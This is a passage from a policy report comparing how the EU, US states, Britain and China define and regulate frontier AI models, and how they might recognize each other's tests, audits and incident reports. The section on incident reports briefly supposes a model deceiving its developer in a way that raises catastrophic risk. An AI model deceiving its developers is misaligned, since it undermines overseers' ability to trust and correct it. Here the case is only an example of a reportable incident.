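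Similar documents can also make it hard to see when a company manages risk poorly. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management.

### Whether one regime becomes the global default

Differences between the laws would matter less if companies followed one government's rules everywhere. Something like this happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it will happen with AI.

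Christoph (2026) thinks that companies mostly will not extend the EU's AI rules to other markets. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store data, and running a weaker version elsewhere would then have saved them nothing. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It can give European customers full risk assessments and others the legal minimum. Maintaining two levels of disclosure costs little compared with building the model.

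Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, not to the products built on it. A company that signs the code would have to make a different version of the model to avoid those measures outside the EU. Since that is expensive, the code becomes the global baseline for its signatories.

The two positions are fairly close. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually require changing the model, and thinks EU rules could shape practice for those models if the EU specifies them early enough. So the disagreement is largely about how many safety measures have to be the same everywhere.

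Weight security is the clearest example of work done for one law that also helps meet others. If A's developer protects its weights well enough for the EU, it has protected them for everyone, because a thief could run a stolen copy in any country. Tests for dangerous capabilities are similar. If the company learns while preparing a European report that A can help with a cyberattack, it will also know this when it assesses risks for California.

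Behavior is easier to vary. A company entering the Chinese market would have to meet content rules that it would not want to apply worldwide. Suppose A uses 500 billion parameters for each token, and its developer fine-tunes a Chinese version on a billion tokens. This would take about 3 × 10^21 operations and cost around $3,400 at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the company needed 100 attempts, compute would be a small part of the budget. Testing would cost more, because fine-tuning can change a model in unexpected ways and each version may need its own risk assessment.

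Iradukunda therefore seems right about security and about risks that a developer must address during the main training run. Christoph's argument works better for reports and for limits that a company can add cheaply afterward. A company can also delay or skip its European release, in which case the EU's rules would not shape the version sold elsewhere.

The way these rules developed also gives little reason to expect a single European default. CSIS doubts that the rules are similar because the EU exported its law, since President Biden's 2023 order was the first influential text and governments then developed their rules in parallel. A company that wants one worldwide routine is more likely to combine the strictest parts of several laws. It might assess the EU's longer list of risks, publish a framework as California requires and use the shortest reporting deadline that could apply.

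### Duplicated work for the largest companies

Model A's developer must notify the European Commission about the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to separate offices in California and New York, and renew its New York ownership statement at least every two years. The model also needs a Chinese filing.

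Much of this work is repetitive, but the company can afford it. If the extra work took 50 employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of revenue. Duplication could do more harm during an emergency, when the few people who understand an incident have to contain it while working out which authorities to notify, by when and on which form.

B's developer does little duplicate work, because only the EU puts its model in the upper category, but five employees at the same salary would cost it 2 percent of its revenue. The same share of revenue at A's developer would pay for 1,000 employees. Making the laws more alike would help B's developer only if the EU relaxed its test. If the American states adopted the EU's threshold for all developers, B's developer would have more work.

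### Uneven coverage of middle-sized and distilled models

An American company that trained a model identical to B and sold it only in the United States would have no frontier duties. This difference is reasonable if Europe is more worried than the United States about what such a model can do. But it means that no one has to report an incident involving B to American authorities, even if it harms people in California.

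D is the more serious case because it is nearly as capable as the best models, its developer cannot recall the weights, and no American frontier law covers it. Meanwhile, the developer of a mediocre model trained with more than 10^26 operations would face what Maldonado calls a "compliance tax".

A developer with a model like A could also respond to the gaps by releasing a distilled version in the United States and keeping the original for internal use. The developer would still have duties under California's law because of the original, but would not need a release report for the version people use. Companies probably would not do this mainly for legal reasons, since small models are also cheaper to run, but the result for the public would be the same.

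When a law leaves out a model, the regulator has no simple way to learn about it. This seems a larger problem than duplicated paperwork, which a company can handle by hiring people.

### Figures that regulators cannot compare

The EU and California laws each cover three of the six models but share only A and C, so a reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that their definitions agreed. China's count would be much larger in practice because it includes ordinary services.

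Checking the lists against each other would be difficult. The European Commission receives providers' compute estimates, but neither California's release report nor New York's ownership statement has an entry for compute, even though compute determines whether California's law applies. To find out whether a European model at 9.8 × 10^25 was really below the American threshold, a state official would have to ask for information that the reporting rules do not require.

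Incident figures will be even harder to combine. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports starting January 1, 2027, and New York's new office must do so starting a year later. Both must anonymize and aggregate the incident data. If A's developer reports one incident to both states, it will appear in both totals, and people outside the two offices may be unable to tell that it is the same event.

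The definitions would produce different incident totals even if every company reported perfectly. Suppose thieves steal frontier models' weights 11 times in a year, and one theft leads to an injury. Under its criterion for weight theft, California would count only the theft that led to the injury. The FRONTIER Act would count all 11, because its definition has no injury requirement for weight theft. New York's original text would have counted any theft that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A rise from one incident to 11 could therefore result from more thefts or simply from Congress passing the FRONTIER Act.

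Regulators could correct for some of this by exchanging the underlying reports. But California's law, as AGORA reproduces it, lists only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients, not foreign regulators. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", might include them.

### How unequal powers could widen the gaps

Maldonado warns that the legal definitions may diverge further. One reason is that the Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold, while California, and probably New York, would need a new statute to change theirs, and the official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise the threshold. California considered a faster method, which would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but amendments removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

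The FRONTIER Act's one-way power to raise the threshold could separate the systems the most. Suppose the bill passed and the official raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26 because more than 200 models were about to cross the old one. If the EU kept its threshold, the American one would be 50 times as high instead of ten times. Models A, C and F would leave the federal category. The states probably couldn't cover them instead because, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill would bar new state obligations on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting.

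If the Commission lowered its threshold to 4 × 10^24 to cover models like D automatically, the gap between the two thresholds would be a factor of 125. Both authorities could be responding to the same improvement in training methods. The Commission would see small models becoming dangerous, while the American official could respond only to the growing number of large ones.

Neither step is certain. The official would have to aim for a threshold that covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, so a large increase would need a good justification. The Commission might also raise its threshold, since the current one already covers models well behind the frontier. Raising it to 10^26 would presumptively exclude B and match the current American figure.

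A change in what the laws measure would be harder to reconcile. The Commission can add benchmarks to its criteria, while the American official could adjust only the amounts of compute, revenue and spending. If the EU began to rely mainly on benchmark scores, an American regulator could no longer use a model's compute to estimate whether the EU covered it.

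## Mutual recognition between unlike regimes

Governments can keep different definitions and still spare companies duplicate work if one authority accepts what another has checked. Trade officials have arranged this for decades with products such as radios, boats and medicines. Doing the same for frontier AI models is harder, mainly because the laws that cover them rarely produce anything a foreign authority could accept.

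### Accepting tests and accepting rules

A government can accept another country's test results while keeping its own rules. For example, a laboratory in Boston checks a radio against the EU's limits on interference, and the EU accepts the report. The manufacturer saves the cost of a second laboratory but still has to meet both sets of rules.

Equivalence goes further, because the government accepts the other country's rules in place of its own. The manufacturer then only has to meet its home country's rules. This saves more work, but the government gives up some control over what it lets in.

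Every regime covers model A from the previous section. If the European Commission accepted American test results, A's developer could reuse a laboratory's report on whether A can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would still have to assess harmful manipulation, which the EU requires and California does not. If the Commission instead treated California's law as equivalent to the EU's, the developer's Californian safety framework would be enough by itself.

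Both forms depend on four conditions, and equivalence is more demanding on each:

| | Accepting test results | Accepting rules as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping scope | Both authorities want the model tested, even if their legal categories differ | Both laws cover the model |
| Similar aims | Both want the same ability measured, such as hacking | Both laws guard against largely the same harms |
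| A trusted authority | A competent laboratory that is independent of the developer | A regulator that enforces its own rules |
| Something definite to recognize | A report on a particular version of the model, with the method and result | A decision, license or audit showing that the company complies |

California does not cover model B, for example, but an American laboratory could still test B's hacking ability for the Commission.

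### Why there is usually no certificate

Frontier AI laws rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's law, New York's law and parts of the EU act together because all of them generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. In California, no official approves a large developer's safety framework. If New York wanted to accept compliance in California, it would find no document confirming that a company complies, and the absence of a fine could mean either that the company complied or that nobody checked.

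The EU has a certification system for some AI. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a testing organization outside the EU do the work of a "notified body", an organization that a member state has authorized to check products, if its home country has an agreement with the EU and it meets the EU's requirements for such bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. But the article belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose models have no certification step, so the EU would have to create one before such an agreement could help their developers.

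On August 1, 2025, the European Commission issued an opinion that the EU's code of practice meets the requirements of the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. However, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A foreign regulator that accepted a company's signature on the code as proof of compliance would give it more weight than the Commission does.

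A harmonized standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would have a stronger effect. Under the AI Act, a provider that meets one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models with systemic risk. If one did, laboratories anywhere could test against the same text.

The audits that Illinois will require come closer to a certificate. *Public Act 104-0538* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated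 and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

A regulator in another country could learn a good deal from this audit report, but not whether the model is safe. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois act, on safety frameworks, release reports and related duties, but does not have to test the model. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. The audit provision also requires "demonstrated competence" but does not set up a system to accredit auditors.

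*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor can see and how much it must rely on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and looks at risks across the whole company. Nobody can yet carry out level 3 or 4, and only level 4 would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

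A scale like this would help with recognition, because an authority could announce which level it will accept wherever the auditor works. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation program and an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Several of the report's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. Still, a regulator probably could not rely on a foreign auditor without something like these two safeguards.

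### Recognition clauses in the state laws

The three American state laws already contain recognition clauses, but only for federal rules. Counsel Stack reproduces California's, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains New York's, and Illinois's is in a section of its act called "Interoperability":

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state can accept | A federal law, regulation or guidance document | Same | Same |
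| Whether it must designate one | No | No | Yes |
| Conditions | Incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and an aim of addressing catastrophic risk | Same | Same, plus independent audits at least as strict as the state's |
| What a developer can satisfy this way | The section on incident reporting | The duty to report incidents | The whole act |
| Copies of federal reports for the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |

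A developer must declare that it will use the federal route. In all three states, breaking the federal rule then also breaks state law, so the state can still enforce it.

California's version doesn't require the federal rule to include reports to the state, so a developer could report a theft of model weights to a federal agency without telling California. New York avoids this problem by requiring copies of the federal reports. Cooley describes this requirement as part of a "federal reciprocity" provision.

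The Illinois clause offers more but is harder to use. The state agency "shall" designate at least one federal rule, but that rule must require audits of both a developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. No federal law now requires such audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large ones, but it would also displace much of the Illinois law, leaving fewer state requirements for the clause to cover. The three states' clauses would be most useful if a federal agency issued reporting rules that left state law in place. A federal scheme that only tested models before release would not qualify under any of them, because it would lack standards for incident reporting.

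The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced separately from the law the state enacted in July 2026, would have recognized foreign rules. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a report on their model. A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU code, or sign a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's similar framework.

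The bill shows that a state can refer to a foreign text in its own statute without signing an agreement with a foreign government. It is a poor model in other respects, because a company could gain protection from liability, even for 100 deaths, by agreeing to follow the EU code, whether or not it had kept to it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". A legislature should require stronger evidence when it offers immunity than when it only excuses a company from filing a second form.

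### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have made more progress by testing models together. In November 2024, the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other members launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Later exercises covered models' safeguards in ten languages, and then AI agents, including the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

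Llama 3.1-405B falls between the EU's compute threshold and the American one. The institutes could still test it together because they did not need to agree on whether it was legally a frontier model.

The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and a good result did not give a developer any legal benefit. They are still useful groundwork, because small differences in method can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 20 percent of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will see it succeed 20 percent of the time, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will see it succeed 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). Neither institute has made a mistake, but a regulator that accepted the first result without knowing the method could badly underestimate the model's hacking ability.

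### Three transatlantic precedents

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered checks on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug factories. Each side agreed to let the other's organizations do the checks but kept its own rules.

The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference and boats. It failed for electrical safety, where the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself, and the EU suspended that part. The part on medical devices never worked as planned. The part on drug inspections did not begin working until after the two sides rewrote it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed the inspectors of each EU country and accepted the last of them in July 2019, 21 years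 after the agreement was signed.

Trade negotiators had promised recognition on behalf of safety agencies that did not yet trust their counterparts. This suggests that AI institutes should observe each other's tests for some time before governments promise to accept the results. It also suggests starting with one kind of test, because the agreement worked for radios even though it failed for electrical safety.

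Derivatives regulation is a better precedent for equivalence. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU and the United States required traders to pass many of them through clearing houses, which collect deposits in case a trader can't pay. Their rules for calculating those deposits differed. The EU assumed that a clearing house would need two days to sell a failed trader's exchange-traded contracts, while the United States assumed one.

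In 2016, after about three years of negotiation, the European Commission accepted the American rules with conditions. It accepted the one-day period for customers' contracts because American clearing houses calculated each customer's deposit separately, which tends to make the total larger. American clearing houses that wanted recognition had to use two days for the clearing firms' own contracts. The American regulator, in turn, let European clearing houses meet many of its requirements by following EU rules.

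Several conditions that frontier AI lacks helped the clearing-house talks succeed. Regulators on both sides already supervised the clearing houses, could inspect them and knew exactly which ones the decision covered. European banks would also have faced much higher costs if the talks had failed. The Commission could still apply the same method to frontier AI by accepting American work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and asking separately for an assessment of manipulation.

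The third precedent shows that courts can strike down an equivalence decision. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a country if the Commission finds that its protection is adequate. The Commission made such a decision for American companies in 2000, under the Safe Harbor scheme. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance programs went too far and Europeans lacked an effective way to challenge them. Thousands of companies had relied on each scheme. The Commission adopted a third decision in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, but the challenger appealed.

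A decision that accepted American AI rules might face a similar legal challenge, since the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights and the state laws don't cover most of those rights. The risk is probably smaller than with personal data, because individuals would find it harder to show that the decision affected them directly. Even so, the Commission would be safer accepting particular tests or reports than accepting an entire foreign law.

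### What trade law adds

World Trade Organization rules encourage recognition but seldom compel it. Under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' product rules as equivalent if those rules achieve the same objectives. They must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the tests are as reliable as their own. Recital 127 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces, supports mutual recognition of conformity assessments in line with the EU's commitments under the agreement.

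The agreement may not cover frontier models, because it deals with goods. A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has a different provision. A member may recognize another's licenses, certificates or requirements, but must give other interested countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that they deserve the same treatment. If the EU recognized American audits, for example, China could ask it to consider Chinese ones. The EU could refuse if the Chinese audits did not meet the same standard, so it would need to write that standard down before making the first deal.

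### Among the American states

California, New York and Illinois could recognize each other's compliance most easily because their laws are so similar. But recognition would also save the least work among these states, since a company can already publish one framework for all three. No state law makes another state's acceptance of a framework sufficient, and no state formally accepts frameworks at all. Recognition would require New York's attorney general to leave a violation to California's, which seems unlikely when either could collect the fine.

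Illinois's audits are the most promising place to start. From 2028, officials in California and New York will be able to read the published reports and use them as evidence without any new law. If either state later required audits too, it could accept the Illinois report and ask only about the points where its own law differs. But a critical report could then lead to fines in three states, which would give developers more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

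### What a state can promise abroad

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. States also need the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with another state or a foreign power. However, the Supreme Court has long held that this requirement covers only some agreements between states, mainly those that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense.

California and the Canadian province of Quebec linked their carbon markets so that a company in either place could use emission permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the link was an unconstitutional foreign agreement, but a federal district court ruled for California in 2020. The decision does not bind other courts, but it supports arrangements in which each side accepts the other's permits under its own law and can stop doing so.

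States also must not interfere with national foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. If the federal government negotiated an AI testing agreement with the EU, courts could block a conflicting state arrangement for the same reason.

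The safest course for California would be to amend its statute so that its Office of Emergency Services could designate foreign reporting rules as well as federal ones. The state could do this unilaterally and withdraw it later. It would be riskier to sign an agreement with the EU to accept each other's reports.

The federal government might also remove the state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. CSIS adds that the order created a litigation task force and outlined limits on federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws. The order does not override any state law by itself, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so agencies or courts would have to act first. A federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act could override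 state laws directly. A foreign government therefore has little reason to spend three years negotiating with a state over a law that Congress could displace.

### The EU and the United States

The United States has no binding federal regime for frontier models that the EU could recognize as equivalent. Even if it did, the AI Act doesn't let the Commission declare a foreign regime for general-purpose models equivalent, though EU laws on derivatives and personal data give it that power in those fields. To recognize a foreign regime, the EU would have to amend the act or conclude an international agreement.

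Test results are a more realistic subject for mutual recognition. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A developer could send these results to the European Commission as evidence if the center allowed it. But the presidential order of June 2026 relies on classified tests, and the Commission can't give much weight to a result if it isn't allowed to see how the testers obtained it.

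Access to the models could be another obstacle. According to CSIS, the US federal government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A European laboratory could not have tested either model under such a ban, even if the two governments trusted each other's methods.

The FRONTIER Act would improve the prospects for mutual recognition, because it would create developer registration, yearly audits and a federal department that could negotiate with the European Commission. The EU would still have to deal alone with models trained using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

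Recognition in the other direction, with an American state accepting the EU code, would be easier on the choice of risks because the code covers all three dangers on the American list. But the state would lose some public information. California requires a large developer to publish its framework, apart from justified redactions, whereas the EU code calls only for a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

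### Britain with either

Britain has no frontier statute, so neither the EU nor an American state could treat British rules as equivalent to its own. But Britain does have a respected testing institute, which signed a memorandum with its American counterpart in April 2024 to work together. The two institutes have since tested models jointly before release. Their cooperation is probably the strongest existing basis for two countries to accept each other's evaluation results.

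The EU and Britain have less to build on. Their 2020 trade agreement covers inspections of drug factories but has no general system for recognizing each other's product tests, although Britain asked for one. Technical cooperation through the international network would be simpler than reopening that agreement. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. It is therefore the only one where a British test result could help a developer meet such a duty.

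If Britain passes an AI law, it could recognize other regimes' rules without waiting for a deal. After leaving the EU, it decided to keep accepting the EU's CE safety mark on many products, although the EU does not accept the British mark in return. A British AI law could similarly accept a safety framework written for California or the EU code. This would partly address the business secretary's worry that companies would avoid the British market, but Britain would have no say when California or the EU changed the requirements.

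### China with any of them

China's filing system does produce a definite result, a filing number, but the tests behind it mostly concern prohibited content and discrimination. California could learn almost nothing from the number about whether a model could help with a biological weapon, nor could Chinese officials learn from a Californian safety framework how a chatbot discusses their political system. The two regimes' aims are too different for them to be treated as equivalent.

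Accepting each other's tests would also be difficult. A European laboratory could test a chatbot with the Chinese standard's question banks, but Chinese officials would probably not let foreigners judge which political answers are acceptable. In tests for dangerous capabilities, each side would fear that the other's testers were learning how to copy the model or use it as a weapon. China is also not a founding member of the network.

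One encouraging case comes from accounting. For years, China did not let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit board announced that it had obtained full access. The agreement required a credible threat and something both sides wanted to keep. Frontier AI has no comparable bargain so far, and an American or European regulator would be asking to see something much more sensitive than accounts.

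As a modest first step, the two governments could agree on how to describe a test, so that each could at least interpret what the other published. They could also set up a contact point for urgent warnings, for example about stolen model weights. Neither step would require one government to accept the other's judgment.

Some analysts doubt that even friendlier governments will get much further soon. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study arguing that private companies hold the data on what models can do, and that serious coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. They also cite Hodes (2026), who expects voluntary commitments to harden gradually into shared assessments and standards. The 1998 agreement fits Hodes's view better, because the FDA came to rely on European inspectors after years of watching how they worked, and no disaster forced it to.

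### What authorities could accept first

Authorities should recognise each other's evaluation results first. An authority can use a foreign result as evidence while keeping its own law and threshold and making its own decision about the model. The evaluation report would need to identify the exact version tested, the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any safeguards the testers switched off. It should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and the same is true of a test result. For example, a result should lapse if the developer trains the model further on hacking tasks.

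Mutual recognition could save a lot of specialist time. Suppose testing a model for biological weapons risks takes specialists four weeks, and three authorities each want a test. Separate tests would take 12 weeks in total. If the authorities accepted one test and each spent a week on its own additional questions, the total would be seven weeks. Few people are qualified to do this work, and each extra test gives more people access to dangerous information.

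Incident reports could come next. The American forms require only four pieces of information, so a developer could send one short notice to every authority and later add the details the EU requires. If the developer sent the copies itself, as New York's clause provides for federal reports, the limits on what California may pass to foreign regulators would not apply. A common form is more realistic than having each regime fully accept the others' reporting rules. New York could not treat the EU code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline. The EU's definition of an incident is wider, but it does not include everything on the American list. A model that deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk, but harmed nobody, could be reportable in the three states without being a serious incident in the EU.

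Recognition of audits will have to wait until at least the first Illinois reports in 2028, and probably until there is a way to accredit auditors. An authority could then start by accepting factual findings, such as whether a company restricts access to its weights, because these depend less on which law the auditor had in mind. It could later accept auditors' opinions that a company's controls are adequate.

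Authorities should accept whole frameworks last, because doing so means accepting another government's choice of which harms matter, how much risk is tolerable and how strictly to enforce the rules. Only the American states are close to agreeing on which harms matter, and no regime has enforced its frontier rules long enough for others to judge how strict it is. Authorities could accept part of a framework earlier. The best candidate is the part on protecting model weights, because every government that worries about theft wants the same thing from it and an outside security team can check whether the protections work.

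## Prospects for a common international definition

Recognition lets each government keep its own definition, but it helps little with models that hardly any law covers. Model D from the earlier comparison, a distilled model with published weights, is outside every American frontier law, and probably only a Commission decision would bring it into the EU's upper category. With a common definition, governments would at least know whether they all wanted to be told about models like D.

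The table compares five possible designs. The last column is a forecast, and a loose one.

| Design | Can outsiders check it? | Does it cover D? | Would Brussels, Washington, London and Beijing accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared description, national thresholds | Only as well as they can check each threshold | Only where a country's threshold is low enough | Probably all four, since it changes little |
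| One way of counting compute | Not without the developer's records | No | The first three fairly easily, Beijing perhaps |
| Capability relative to the best models | Yes, for released models | Yes | Brussels and London already use similar words, but all four would argue over the tests |
| Developer size | Revenue often, spending rarely | No | Unlikely, because state-funded laboratories could escape it |
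| A list kept by a joint body | Yes, by looking the model up | Yes, if the body adds it | London and perhaps Brussels, but not Washington or Beijing soon |

### A shared description with national thresholds

President Biden's 2023 order worked this way within one country. It gave a general description, and the Department of Commerce was to set the technical conditions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this pairing as a way to combine the legitimacy of a statute with the speed and expertise of an agency.

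In an international version, governments would agree on the description and each would set its own numerical threshold. China, the EU, the United States and Britain all endorsed the Bletchley description in 2023, but that didn't change anyone's duties. With separate thresholds, Model B, at 4 × 10^25 operations, would still be in the EU's upper category and outside California's.

The design would be more useful if each government also had to tell the others when a model crossed its threshold. American officials would then learn about B even though no American frontier law covers it.

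### One way of counting compute

Governments could also keep their own thresholds and agree only on how to calculate total training compute. A developer would fill in one form, with separate lines for pretraining, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data and compute inherited from earlier models.

The developer in the earlier example used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 for private synthetic data. A Californian official who left out the synthetic data could see from the form why the EU's total was above 10^26. If both governments then adopted the same counting rule, their totals would match.

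In 2024, Belfield proposed a much more ambitious plan, in which an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would harmonize and monitor national rules. He thought 10^26 operations had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced AI chips. To find secret training runs, inspectors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A late response might mean that the chip was being used for an unreported run, but the inspectors would not see what it was computing.

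The plan relies on the small number of companies that make such chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

He was wrong to call 10^26 a common standard, since the EU had adopted 10^25 three months before he wrote. He also assumed that AI progress would keep depending mainly on compute, and said major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his plan. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests this has started to happen.

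A common counting rule would remain more useful after that change than a common threshold, because regulators would still want comparable figures. It would not change D's status, because D's 5 × 10^24 operations are below both thresholds under any counting rule.

### Capability relative to the current best

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

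Brundage and colleagues, who quote the Forum's definition, use a similar one in their auditing paper. Theirs covers any general-purpose model or system that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a wide range of general benchmarks.

Suppose the best widely deployed model scored 70 on some index in December 2025, and the best one in December 2026 scores 90. A new model that scores 72 is at the frontier under both definitions, and one that scores 68 on general benchmarks usually isn't under either. The definitions give different answers in less ordinary cases:

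- The model that scores 68 is better at hacking than any model that has been out for a year. The Forum's wording could include it. The auditing paper's would not, although Brundage and colleagues suggest that a definition could add separate thresholds for particular dangers.
- In December 2025, a company was secretly using a model that scored 75. The Forum's comparison ignores that model because the company never deployed it widely. If "state-of-the-art" includes it, the new model that scores 72 is more than a year behind, and its developer has no way of knowing.

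The Forum's wording is therefore easier for outsiders to apply, at least to models they can use. Outsiders could not test model F, because its developer uses it only internally.

Both definitions also depend on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that a sudden advance would leave many. If the best score had risen only from 88 to 90 over the year, a model that scored 85 would be outside the definition, even though it would have qualified easily in the first example and its ability to help with a weapon would be the same in both cases.

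A fixed reference point avoids this problem. In May 2024, the California Senate passed a version of the state's later-vetoed bill that covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, about 3.7 × 10^24 operations would be enough to match that performance by 2027, which is less than D used. A developer could also forecast a model's performance before training, though less reliably than it could count operations.

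The fixed test has the opposite weakness. It covers more models every year and eventually includes ordinary ones. *Legal Considerations* says legislators dropped it after critics said the bill would stifle innovation. They replaced it with a $100 million cost condition, which would have covered fewer models as compute became cheaper.

Any capability test also needs agreed benchmarks. The EU has not published benchmarks for its own category, and the American presidential order of June 2026 relies on classified tests that a foreign regulator could not repeat. China and other governments would probably want a say in writing the benchmark questions.

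### Company size and a joint list

A size test would be the simplest to write into an agreement, but exchange rates would affect the result. A Japanese developer with revenue of 80 billion yen would be over the American states' threshold at 150 yen to the dollar (about $533 million) but under it at 165 (about $485 million). Governments could fix the rate for a year at a time, but they would have more trouble with state-funded laboratories, which may have little revenue. The United States would be unlikely to sign an agreement that covered OpenAI but not a Chinese government laboratory with an equally strong model.

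A joint list of frontier models would avoid the need for an exact formula. The Financial Stability Board, through which major economies coordinate financial rules, publishes a yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The list includes American, European, British and Chinese banks. Supervisors score each bank in five equally weighted categories, such as size and cross-border business, and can use their judgment to adjust the result. National authorities then use their own laws to require the listed banks to hold extra capital.

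A joint body for AI could score models on their test results, their reach and whether their weights are public, and use the scores to decide which models to list. Each government could then decide what the developers of listed models must do. Such a body could list model D the week after its release.

The banking list had advantages that an AI list would lack. Supervisors already had the banks' data, and the 2008 crisis had shown governments what a bank failure could cost. An AI body would need access to models across borders. Brundage and colleagues point out that China's rules on storing data locally and American export controls could both keep foreign testers out. As of January 2026, they knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese system before its release.

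The US government also objects in principle. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. China has called for a larger UN role in AI governance, so it might accept a UN list more readily than one kept by the network of AI institutes, which it has not helped build.

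### Using compute and capability together

The best definition on technical grounds would probably have two triggers. It would cover a model from the start of training if the model's planned compute exceeded a threshold, and after release if tests showed that the model was less than a year behind the best one. The compute trigger would cover A, C and F, and the test trigger would cover D. The definition would not cover E, and whether it covered B would depend on where governments set the threshold and how well B did on the tests.

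This approach is close to what the EU's law already allows, but a published benchmark would replace much of the Commission's discretion. It would still miss a capable model that was trained with little compute and used only inside the company that developed it, since neither trigger would reveal it. Requiring companies to report their strongest internal models, regardless of compute, would cover such models better.

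### Wording that governments have already shared

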